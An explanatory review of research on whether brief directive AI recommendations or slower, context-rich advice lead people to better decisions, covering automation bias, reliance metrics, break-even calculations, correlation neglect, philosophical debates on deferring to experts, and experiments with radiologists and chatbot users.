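# Quick AI Answers or Slower, Context-Rich Advice: Which Leads People to Better Decisions

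## What exactly is being compared, and what counts as a better outcome?

AI decision support is software that uses artificial intelligence to help a person make a decision while leaving the decision to them. Hospitals use it to read scans, banks use it to assess loans, and many people now ask general-purpose chatbots about their health, work and relationships. Some of this advice is a directive recommendation, which names one answer or action with little or no supporting material. Context-rich advice adds reasons, alternatives, evidence or facts about the person's situation, and takes longer to produce or use. Researchers have run many experiments on which form leads people to better decisions, but interpreting the results requires knowing what each study changed and what it measured.

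A doctor is looking at a chest scan that shows a small shadow on one lung. One AI system gives her a single line: "Probable cancer, refer for biopsy." Another gives her a full page, which covers the shadow's size and edges, two harmless conditions that can look the same, and questions about whether the patient smokes, has had a recent infection, or has an older scan for comparison. The extra information doesn't necessarily improve her decision, since she may read only the top of the page or start to doubt a diagnosis she had right.

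### Four differences inside "fast against slow"

The contrast between a fast one-line system and a slow page combines four differences, and a designer can change any one of them without changing the others.

The most visible difference is what the output contains. It may be a diagnosis alone, or a diagnosis with reasons, rival diagnoses and evidence. Some designs, such as evaluative AI, give the evidence for and against each option without recommending one. Others give only an alert, which can be an attention signal that marks a scan as deserving careful thought or an action signal that specifies what to do.

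An answer's length is separate from how much it draws on the user's situation. A page of textbook reasoning about lung shadows can have little to do with a particular patient, while a single line can be based on her whole medical record. The system may get details of the situation from files or by asking a clarifying question, which is a question about the user's needs or situation asked before giving advice.

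The doctor may also see the advice either before she forms her own judgement (an AI-first arrangement) or after (a human-first arrangement).

Finally, there is the time a person takes to decide, which the software can influence but not determine. Designers who want people to take longer sometimes add cognitive forcing, which are interface steps that make people think before accepting advice, such as requiring them to give their own answer first or to wait.

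An answer's speed and its richness can vary independently. A system could process an image for two minutes and return one word, or hold that word back for thirty seconds so that the doctor looks for herself. A language model can write a whole page in seconds, and a doctor with forty scans left may only glance at the first line. If a trial compares an instant one-line answer with a delayed full page and doctors do better with the page, the trial cannot show whether the reasons, the facts about the patient, the order of events or the extra time made the difference.

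### Automation bias

The best-known worry about short, confident advice comes from aviation. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) recounts that researchers first described automation bias while studying how flight crews work with automated equipment, and that others later documented it in clinical decision support. Autopilots had failed to eliminate crashes, partly because imperfect guidance made people complacent. Skitka and colleagues, quoted in *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, concluded from this background that automated cues seem to make people less likely to look for other information or to work through all the information they have.

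Mosier and colleagues formally define automation bias as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a definition quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of automated advice in hiring. This bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong cue, as when the system labels a harmless cyst as cancer and the doctor orders a biopsy. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the software marks nothing and the doctor misses a nodule she would have found unaided. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) describes the same errors with drug alerts. A false alert can lead a clinician to reject a suitable medicine, and when an alert is missing, a dangerous prescription can go unnoticed.

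Automation bias is defined by how people look for and weigh information, so a wrong decision alone does not prove it. The doctor may have checked everything and still misjudged the scan. The causes are also unsettled, since the prescribing study mentions people who follow a wrong recommendation even after looking at the information needed to check it.

### Reliance, trust and complementarity

Most recent studies measure reliance, which is whether people act on the advice. Reliance differs from trust, which is an attitude towards the adviser, and either can occur without the other. For example, a doctor may distrust the software and still follow it because the clinic is running late.

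Over-reliance means following AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting AI advice that is right. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) connects these ideas with the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation that Parasuraman and Riley described in 1997. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Fok and Weld give this as a common definition in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), but add that the literature has not defined the term well.

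Complementarity means that the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. If a doctor alone is right on 80% of scans and the AI on 85%, their joint score must be above 85% to count. A joint score of 83% would fall short, even though the doctor would have improved and her patients would be better off. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) uses this definition, but *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) requires the pair only to beat the AI. A doctor who scores 90% alone and 88% with an AI that scores 85% would meet the second definition, even though she is more accurate without the AI.

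### The judge and adviser experiment

To see whether advice changed a decision, a researcher needs to know what the person would have decided without it. Psychologists who studied human advice had already developed a design for this, called the judge–advisor system. A "judge" answers a question, receives advice, and answers again. This design, with AI as the adviser, has become the standard experiment in the field. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 used a multi-step design like this.

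The experiment by Schemmer and colleagues is a typical case. They recruited 200 people online and showed each of them 16 hotel reviews, some genuine and some fake. Participants classified each review and rated their confidence, then saw the AI's prediction and could change their answer. For half of the participants, the words that had most influenced the prediction were also highlighted. Each correct decision earned a small bonus. The AI was right on 86% of reviews overall, but the researchers chose the 16 so that it was wrong on half of them, which gave them enough bad advice to study.

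When the first answer and the advice differ, and one of them is right, four outcomes are possible.

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

Schemmer and colleagues turn these outcomes into two rates:

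- Relative AI reliance is the number of times that people gave up a wrong answer for right advice, divided by all the cases in which their first answer was wrong and the advice was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the number of times that people kept a right answer against wrong advice, divided by all the cases in which their first answer was right and the advice was wrong.

Participants who saw only the bare prediction had a relative self-reliance of 72% and a relative AI reliance of 30%. They were fairly good at resisting bad advice but rejected most of the good advice that could have corrected them. Their accuracy of 54% would not have shown this on its own.

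Both rates exclude cases in which the judge and the adviser agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether a judge who then keeps her answer relied on the AI or on herself. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis examined, however, ten used an older method that includes such cases and counts a person who starts wrong, receives wrong advice and stays wrong as over-relying. Two studies can therefore report different rates of over-reliance for identical behaviour.

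The design has a drawback for any comparison of quick and slow advice. Everyone must answer before seeing the AI's advice, and requiring a first answer is itself a form of cognitive forcing. A doctor who commits to a diagnosis first may look harder at the scan, or may cling to her initial answer. Schoeffer and colleagues raise this anchoring problem and note that in many real settings people never decide independently before seeing the AI's advice. They therefore study people who see the task and the advice together. That is closer to much ordinary use, but the researcher can't observe what each person would have answered alone.

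### Why agreement with the AI is a poor measure

The simplest measure to collect is how often the final decision matches the advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) calls this the agreement fraction. It also reports the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the AI's answer. For numerical estimates, the weight of advice measures how far a person moves towards the adviser's estimate. If a doctor first estimates the shadow at 20 mm, the AI says 30 mm and the doctor settles on 25 mm, the doctor has moved half of the way, a weight of 0.5.

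The switch fraction and the weight of advice at least distinguish influence from coincidental agreement. But none of the three measures accounts for whether the advice was right, and Schoeffer and colleagues show that the same rate of agreement can go with very different accuracy. Suppose that an AI is right on seven of ten yes-or-no cases and a doctor follows it on seven. If she follows it on the seven where it is right and overrides the other three, her accuracy is 100%. If she accepts all three wrong answers and only four of the right ones, her accuracy is 40%. Her agreement with the AI is 70% both times. If she followed it on seven cases but could not tell good advice from bad, her accuracy would average 58%, which is worse than the 70% she would get by letting the AI decide.

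Even a combined score for appropriate reliance can mislead. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reported an experiment in which written explanations raised the overall score by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and by 3.8 points with another. But when the advice was wrong, participants correctly overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference well within chance. The higher score was therefore not evidence that people had become better at spotting bad advice. If the AI is right in most of the test cases, an interface that only makes people accept its advice more often will still score higher.

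These measures are even harder to apply to conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues ask what counts as reliance when a chatbot argues for two options, or when a user accepts its argument but rejects its conclusion. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that for personal and moral advice there may be no single correct answer to score against. Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging such advice by what happens to the person afterwards, such as whether she reached her goal, which may take days or weeks to find out.

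### The outcomes that studies use

The most common outcome is accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct, which 16 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed report. In medicine, accuracy is often used as a proxy for later health outcomes. In MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial that Sánchez reviews, screening with AI support detected more cancers than standard reading. The researchers then had to check whether more cancers were surfacing between screening rounds, and the rate was no worse than with standard reading.

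Time is an outcome separate from accuracy. In MASAI, the reading workload fell by about 44%, which matters to a service short of radiologists even if accuracy stays the same.

Some studies also ask people how confident they are in their decisions. Confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy. For example, a well-calibrated doctor is right about nine in ten of the scans for which she reports 90% confidence. Advice that makes her more confident but no more accurate does some harm, because she will be less inclined to order another test or ask a colleague.

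Researchers measure later performance without help less than any other outcome. Sánchez found direct clinical evidence in only one study, from four endoscopy centres in Poland. Doctors there found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies before AI came into routine use and in 22.4% afterwards. The comparison was not randomized and covered the three months before and the three months after, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some or all of the fall. In a randomized trial, the same type of tool had raised detection from 40.4% to 54.8% while doctors were using it.

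Which of two designs is better can depend on which of these outcomes is measured. Suppose, with invented figures, that doctors using the one-line system get 90 of 100 lung scans right, spend one minute on each and report 90% confidence on average. With the full page, they get 92 right, spend four minutes on each and report 99% confidence. When the hospital turns both systems off for a month, the doctors who had used the one-line system get 78 right and those who had used the full page get 84. The full page leads to better accuracy and later unaided performance, while the one-line system leads to better calibration and far more correct readings an hour (54 against about 14). A clinic with a long backlog and a hospital that trains junior doctors could reasonably choose different systems.

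## When is it rational simply to take the answer?

A person who accepts every answer from an AI system is right as often as the system is. If the system is right 85% of the time and she would be right 80% of the time alone, accepting every answer is sensible, and reading a page of reasons before each decision may only give her more chances to reject good advice. Judging each answer herself makes her more accurate than the system only if she corrects wrong answers more often than she rejects right ones.

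### The break-even point

The accuracy of a person working with an AI follows from four numbers:

T = a·c + (1 − a)·(1 − w)·h

T is the share of final decisions that are correct, and a is the AI's accuracy. The person follows right advice at the rate c and wrong advice at the rate w, and h is the chance that her own answer is correct when she overrides wrong advice. The term a·c covers cases where the AI is right and she follows it. The rest of the formula covers cases where the AI is wrong, she overrides it and she finds the right answer herself. On a yes-or-no question h is 1, because rejecting the wrong answer leaves only the right one. With several possible diagnoses h is lower, and it is lower still if the AI tends to fail on the same scans that she finds hard.

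Suppose h is 0.6 and a doctor given a directive recommendation follows 95% of right advice and 80% of wrong advice. These invented rates are close to some measured ones. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that people who consulted a chatbot on reasoning puzzles followed over 90% of its right answers and about 80% of its wrong ones. Suppose also that richer advice, with reasons and alternatives, makes the doctor more selective, so that she follows 88% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice.

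| | AI right on 60% of cases | AI right on 72% | AI right on 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive form | 61.8% | 71.8% | 82.6% |
| Richer form | 64.8% | 71.8% | 79.3% |
| Accepting every answer | 60.0% | 72.0% | 85.0% |

The richer form leads to better decisions with the weaker AI, and the directive form does with the stronger one. The two do equally well when the AI is right in 72% of cases. Compared with the richer form, the directive form gains 0.07 on each case where the AI is right (0.95 against 0.88) and loses 0.18 on each case where it is wrong (the difference of 0.30 in following wrong advice, times 0.6). If a is the share of cases where the AI is right, the gains and losses balance when a × 0.07 = (1 − a) × 0.18, which gives a = 0.72.

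The bottom row of the table shows that wherever the directive form beats the richer form in this example, accepting every answer does better still. When the AI is 85% accurate, the doctor with the directive form rejects about four right answers in every hundred cases and gains fewer than two correct decisions by overriding wrong ones. But this result depends on the invented rates. If she followed 96% of right advice instead of 95%, the directive form would be the best of the three whenever the AI's accuracy was between about 69% and 75%.

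Counting the extra time that the richer form takes lowers the AI accuracy at which the two forms are equally good. Suppose the richer form takes three minutes longer per decision. With an AI that is right on 60% of cases, it produces three more correct decisions per hundred but takes 300 more minutes, or 100 minutes per extra correct decision. A clinic that values a correct decision at less than 100 minutes of a doctor's time should use the directive form even with this weak AI. If the clinic values a correct decision at 150 minutes, the two forms are equally good when the AI is right on 64% of cases, down from 72% when time is ignored.

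Some errors also do more harm than others. The software's mistakes may be mostly missed cancers, while a doctor who wrongly rejects its advice may usually just order an unnecessary scan. If a mistake when the AI is wrong does three times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the AI accuracy at which the two forms tie rises to about 89%, so the richer form is better with an AI that is right in 85% of cases. If such a mistake does only a third as much harm, the tie falls to about 46%.

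In practice, a is the hardest of the four numbers for a user to know, because it has to be the accuracy for the kind of case in front of her. Software that is right on 85% of all scans may be right on only 60% of the unusual ones. Taking the answer is then a good policy for most of her patients but a poor one for those with unusual scans, and she can't tell from a one-line answer which kind of case she has.

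### What a bare answer leaves out

The formula counts an answer as right or wrong, but many recommendations combine an estimate of the facts with a judgement about what matters. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a system estimates a 35% chance that a patient has a disease. Its designers set it to recommend treatment only above 50%, so it displays "Do not treat."

A threshold of 50% is correct only if treating a sick patient does as much good as treating a healthy one does harm. For this patient, the benefit of treatment if she has the disease is four times the harm if she doesn't. Treatment is therefore worthwhile when four times the chance of disease exceeds the chance of no disease, which happens at any risk above 20%. Among 100 patients like her, treating everyone would benefit 35 sick people by four units each and harm 65 healthy people by one unit each, for a net gain of 75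 units, whereas following the advice would gain nothing.

The recommendation is bad for the patient even if the system's estimate of her risk is perfect. A study that scored only accuracy would miss this problem, because "do not treat" matches the true diagnosis for 65 of the 100 patients. The study would rate the advice as mostly right and give a lower score to a doctor who treated all 100.

The doctor can't correct the advice from the bare answer either, because the same three words would appear whether the risk was 2% or 49%. If the screen showed "35% risk", she could compare it with the patient's own threshold, and it would take no longer to read. Advice can therefore be short and still include what she needs, provided she knows how to set a threshold. Longer advice doesn't guarantee this, since a full page on how the disease develops could omit the number.

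### When the person and the AI share their evidence

An accurate adviser can be of little use to someone who already has the same information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an adviser with independent evidence can add, using the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have the disease and 1% of the people who don't. One flag raises the chance of disease only to 6.5%, because healthy people are so numerous that most flags are false. If both flag the same patient on independent evidence, the chance is 83.1%. A doctor who treats patients only when the chance of disease is at least 20% would therefore treat after two flags but not after one.

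Now suppose the doctor and the AI both respond to the same shadow on an X-ray, so they always flag the same patients. The AI's flag then adds nothing, and the chance stays at 6.5%. A doctor who takes the agreement as independent confirmation will believe the chance is 83% and start treatment. Treating overlapping evidence as if it were separate is called correlation neglect.

Amin and colleagues split the effect of AI assistance into two parts: the value the AI's information would add to what a person already has if she used it perfectly, and the penalty for using it imperfectly. Assistance makes her worse off when the penalty is larger than the added value. They measure overlap as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already holds, and argue that it can stay roughly constant as models improve, because an AI that draws more evidence from the same pool picks up new and redundant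 material in about the same proportions. A better score on a benchmark, where the AI works alone, may therefore come partly from evidence that an expert user already had.

The same group developed the idea in late 2026 in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which models a person who must choose between two answers. She bases her decision on a weighted sum of her own evidence and the evidence the AI reports. The weights depend on how well she allows for the overlap between the two and on her trust, a multiplier on the AI's evidence that equals 1 when she applies no discount. If she ignores the overlap completely, there are three possible outcomes: the pair is more accurate than either alone, the person is better off without the AI, or the AI does best without the person.

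Their formulas show how overlap affects a person who is right 76% of the time alone, has a trust of 1 and ignores the overlap. If half of the AI's evidence is already hers, the pair is more accurate than either alone when the AI's own accuracy is below about 82%. Above that level, the AI does better alone. If 90% is already hers, the pair is best only when the AI's accuracy is between about 74% and 77%. With an AI weaker than that, she does worse than she would alone. As the AI's accuracy rises from chance to about 65%, hers falls from 76% to 75%, so improving a very weak AI can make her less accurate. That drop of about one percentage point is the most she loses in this case from double counting at a trust of 1.

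Kong and colleagues then fitted the model to ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker answered alone and then saw a response from GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b, both released in 2024. The analysis covers 2,199 answers from 315 workers. Their accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4% after they saw the AI's response, yet they gave its evidence only about a quarter of the weight they should have. Workers shown GPT-4o's responses reached 85.1%, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4o alone. Those shown Llama's reached 79.5%, compared with 78.7% for Llama alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

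Zewe (2026), in the MIT announcement *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, presents as a key finding that people can do worse when they fail to notice that an AI is repeating what they already know. The ChatBench data are weak evidence for this. They rule out the possibility that workers ignored this overlap completely, but can't show how far workers allowed for it. Overlap was also low, at about 20% in maths, 4% in physics and close to zero in moral reasoning. At the low level of trust that Kong and colleagues measured, the model predicts harm only when overlap exceeds about 86%. The experiment therefore never reached the conditions in which double counting should hurt. Its main lesson is that people gave good advice too little weight, perhaps partly because they anchored on their own first answers.

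Some evidence from professionals supports this. In an interview published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher describes an experiment in which more than 225 radiologists gave too little weight to an AI's readings of X-rays, almost entirely because they treated the AI as less accurate than it was. Fact-checkers in a related experiment also underused an AI tool, but mainly because they overrated their own information.

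More trust in the AI would not have helped everywhere. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that settled each disagreement using only the worker's stated confidence and the AI's record on that question. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in about 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the real workers, and accuracy rose by 2.6 percentage points. With Llama, the rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the workers. Kong and colleagues think this is because the workers, unlike the rule, could read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning. If so, the content of the advice was useful with the weaker AI, which made more mistakes for workers to catch. They did not test this explanation, and their model can't test it because it assumes that a bare answer, a probability and a written explanation all carry the same information.

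### Should an expert's verdict replace one's own reasons?

Philosophers have long disputed what a layperson should do with her own reasons once she knows what an expert thinks. Joseph Raz argued that a legitimate authority's directive replaces the reasons a person would otherwise have weighed, and Linda Zagzebski extended the idea from action to belief. Under Zagzebski's Preemption Thesis, a person who learns that an authority believes something should adopt the belief and let the fact that the authority holds it replace all her earlier reasons on the matter (summarised in Jäger, 2016, *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*).

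Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, proposes that people treat experts as advisers rather than authorities. A layperson would then take an expert's word as strong evidence and weigh it together with everything else she knows. This fits a more general position that philosophers call the total evidence view, which holds that no relevant evidence should be set aside.

The case for pre-emption begins with double counting. Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, imagines a pupil called Sara who learns that, according to Einstein, two events are not always either simultaneous or not. Her everyday experience tells her otherwise. But Einstein had everyday experience too, as well as much more evidence and greater skill in physics. If Sara adds her experience to his verdict, she will move at least slightly away from his view. That is probably a mistake, because his view is already the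 better response to evidence that includes hers.

In *Epistemic Authority*, Constantin and Grundmann use undercutting defeat to explain why a layperson's own reasons lose their force. Undercutting defeat occurs when someone learns that her evidence doesn't support what it seemed to support. In Grundmann's example, a man sees widgets that look red, then learns that a red lamp is shining on them, so he can no longer judge their colour by how they look. Similarly, an authority's belief gives a layperson reason to think that someone has already evaluated her evidence better than she could, so she should stop relying on it directly.

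This defence is narrower than Zagzebski's thesis. Grundmann limits it to cases where the layperson has no reason to think that any of these things is true:

- She has relevant evidence that the expert lacks.
- The expert's judgement rests on reasons from outside the field.
- Different answers to the same evidence could be equally reasonable.

Lackey's main objection concerns absurd advice. If a doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour, the patient should refuse, but someone who has set aside all her own reasons seems to have no grounds for refusing. Grundmann replies that she keeps any reasons that come from outside medicine, such as the knowledge that other doctors disagree. He also accepts that people should sometimes believe what strikes them as plainly false, as when a logic teacher tells a beginner that an argument is valid and has no time to explain why. Machines can also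 give absurd answers, and Grundmann's own examples include a calculator that displays "2+2=5". His reply about outside reasons works less well for someone alone with a chatbot, who may have no second expert to consult.

*Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* raises a later objection, about experts who exploit the people who defer to them. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, partially defends preemption, arguing that a layperson may rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz, in *Yet Another Argument Against Preemption*, argue that the preemption principle is false under reasonable assumptions about reliability. Jäger's objection concerns a person who already agrees with the authority, perhaps for the same reasons. Under preemption, a doctor who has correctly diagnosed a patient would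 have to replace her understanding of the case with the bare fact that the software agrees, and could find it harder to notice when a new test result undermines the diagnosis.

Judging by the weights in Kong and colleagues' model, the two sides are closer than they appear. If the AI has all of the doctor's evidence and more, the ideal weight on her own evidence is zero, so a person who weighs everything correctly will do what pre-emption requires. But if the AI has twice as much evidence as the doctor and has seen only half of hers, the ideal rule gives her evidence two-thirds as much weight as the AI's, and ignoring it would lose information. Whether to simply take the answer therefore depends largely on how much of the person's own evidence the adviser has seen. Grundmann thinks that an expert has typically considered everything a layperson has. That is plausible for Einstein and Sara,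 but much less so for a chatbot that has read three typed sentences about a patient the doctor has just examined.

In the rare-disease example, pre-emption gives the right result if the doctor and the AI have responded to the same shadow. She should not count that evidence twice, so the chance of disease stays at 6.5%. If her flag comes from something she noticed at the bedside, Grundmann's own conditions allow her to keep it, and combining the two flags raises the chance of disease to 83.1%. Lackey's approach gives the right result in both cases, but only if the doctor knows where the AI's flag came from, which she can't learn from a one-line answer.

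The break-even example is more favourable to pre-emption. In principle, a person who follows Lackey's approach and weighs the evidence perfectly would never do worse than one who accepts every answer. The invented doctor weighs it imperfectly, and when the AI is right on 85% of cases, using her own judgement at all makes her less accurate. When the AI is right on 60% of cases, her judgement helps, but pre-emption may not apply there anyway, because Grundmann counts an adviser as an expert only if it is more reliable than the person it advises.

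Neither view supports following "Do not treat" in the treatment example. The system may be an authority on the patient's risk, and if it is, its estimate of 35% should replace her own guess. But it isn't an authority on how much she values being cured compared with avoiding a needless treatment, and on Grundmann's account her own reasons on that question still count. Lackey's approach also lets her weigh those values, but under either approach she needs the risk estimate, which the screen doesn't show.

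## Do confident single answers lead people into error?

A one-line answer gives people little to check, so they may follow a wrong answer as readily as a right one. In simulated flight tasks, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave people an automated aid that was reliable but not perfect, along with instruments that showed the true state of the aircraft. In one experiment, people with the aid monitored less well than people who had only the instruments. They missed events that the aid failed to announce and followed some instructions that the instruments contradicted. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that people followed fewer wrong instructions when they had to answer for their accuracy, a result cited in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026).

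### Wrong suggestions in medicine

The best-known clinical experiment is by Dratsch and colleagues, and Sánchez gives its results in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, which made the system seem credible. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

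| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists' experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right but a large difference when it was wrong. Even so, the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion. This comparison of wrong and right suggestions does not show how well the radiologists would have done without one.

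A smaller experiment with brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, includes that missing comparison. Nine readers examined 20 cases both with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable when they worked alone and only 23.3% when they saw the AI's mark. The figure fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers. Each group contributed only 30 readings of these scans, so this is weak evidence that experts are immune to the AI's false marks.

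An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. The readers caught a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed when they worked without the prompts, and 39% when they worked with them.

Doctors are also vulnerable to wrong advice from language models. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a randomized trial with ChatGPT-4o. The 44 participating physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six written cases and could choose to consult the model's suggestions. One group got unaltered suggestions, while the other got suggestions with serious clinical errors that the researchers had planted in three of the cases. The physicians who received the errors reasoned less accurately.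 AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, reports that they scored 14 percentage points below the other group's 84.9%, and that their first-choice diagnoses were 18.3 points less accurate.

Both groups had AI advice, so the trial can't support the newsletter's claim that AI exposure caused this drop. It measures how much worse physicians did with bad AI advice than with ordinary AI advice, not whether they would have done better without AI. All the physicians had taken the training course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped, only that it was not enough to protect them from bad advice.

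All of these experiments contain far more errors than a good system would make. Sánchez makes this point about the mammography study, where 30% of the later suggestions were wrong and the readings had no consequences for patients. The experiments measure susceptibility, which is how likely a person is to go along with an error when one appears. As the break-even formula showed, net harm also depends on how often errors appear and how much right advice helps. If the inexperienced radiologists behaved the same way with a system that was wrong on 5% of mammograms, they would rate about 77% correctly, compared with 62% at the experiment's error rate. The experiment can't show whether 77% is better or worse than their unaided score.

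### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured both the harm from wrong answers and the benefit from right ones. Their data cover 1,372 people and 9,593 answers, mostly from three main experiments. Participants worked on seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

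Participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on about half the problems and the tempting wrong answer on the others, each with a short rationale.

In the first experiment, 359 people worked on problems in a laboratory, a third of them without a chatbot. The others opened the chatbot on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, figures that PsyPost rounded. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the problems. People with it solved 71.0% when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones, a gain of 25 points and a loss of 14. The results for people with the chatbot include problems on which they never opened it. If it had no effect on those problems, the loss was about 27 points on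 the problems where they did open it.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people accept the AI's answer without examining it. They count every wrong answer a person followed as surrender. This overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were ones people tend to reach by themselves. Someone who had already settled on 10 cents and then read "10 cents" would count as surrendering. The fall in accuracy is a better measure of what the chatbot changed, since it allows for the mistakes people make unaided.

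The chatbot also made people more confident. Average confidence was 65.3% without it and 77.0% with it, while overall accuracy rose only from 46% to about 51%. People were overconfident in both groups, by about 20 points without the chatbot and 26 points with it.

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had 30 seconds for each problem. The limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on a single problem without the chatbot, and from 51.9% to 38.9% on the problems with it. Shaw and Nave had expected hurried people to rely on the chatbot more, but they opened it slightly less often and followed its wrong answers at about the same rate (72.3%, compared with 74.6% without a limit). Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 points whether the chatbot was right, wrong or unavailable. Across all three experiments, people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answers reached the right answer about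 three-quarters of the time. Under time pressure they did so less than a third of the time, perhaps partly because running out of time counted as a wrong answer.

The third experiment tested whether paying people for accuracy would make them more careful. Some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the other participants rejected 20.0%. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92.2% against 87.6%), so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones instead of simply trusting the chatbot less. The experiment can't separate the effect of the rewards from that of the feedback, which would also have shown people that the chatbot was often wrong.

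The table compares people's accuracy with and without the chatbot. Based on these results, the last column shows the break-even point, which is the share of problems the chatbot would have to get right for its users to match people working alone.

| Condition | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
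| Third experiment, no incentives or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third experiment, with both | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

A chatbot that was wrong half the time therefore still helped people on balance in the first two conditions and made little overall difference in the last. If the chatbot had been right on 90% of the problems, and participants in the first experiment had followed its answers at the same rates, they would have solved about 67% of the problems, compared with 46% on their own.

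That net benefit depends on how hard the problems were. People working alone got more than half of them wrong, so the chatbot's right answers could often correct a mistake, while many of its wrong answers went to people who would have been wrong anyway. A specialist who is right on 95% of cases has much less to gain and more to lose. The results for incentives and feedback are consistent with this. They raised accuracy by 22 points when people worked alone but by only 15 when the chatbot was wrong. The loss from wrong answers, relative to working alone, therefore grew from about 12 points to 19, even though people rejected twice as many of them. The figures for working alone in this experiment come from one problem per person, so they are less precise than the others.

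None of these experiments varied the chatbot's error rate, so the 67% figure could be too high. People who rarely see a mistake may stop checking and follow a larger share of the chatbot's mistakes.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

In Shaw and Nave's experiments, every answer was either right or wrong. In many real decisions, a person can also admit that she doesn't know, then look further or ask someone else. Marcoccia and colleagues studied this third option in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform or the vehicle a character drives. Online text rarely mentions such details, and the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always answered the questions incorrectly. Participants could leave any question unanswered or write that they didn't know.

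In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. The AI tool had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers. This time, people without AI declined 44% of the questions and people who could consult it declined 3%.

Later experiments added financial incentives for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In Studies 2 and 3, the third and fourth of the five experiments, people chose whether to ask the AI. In Study 4, the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

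| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
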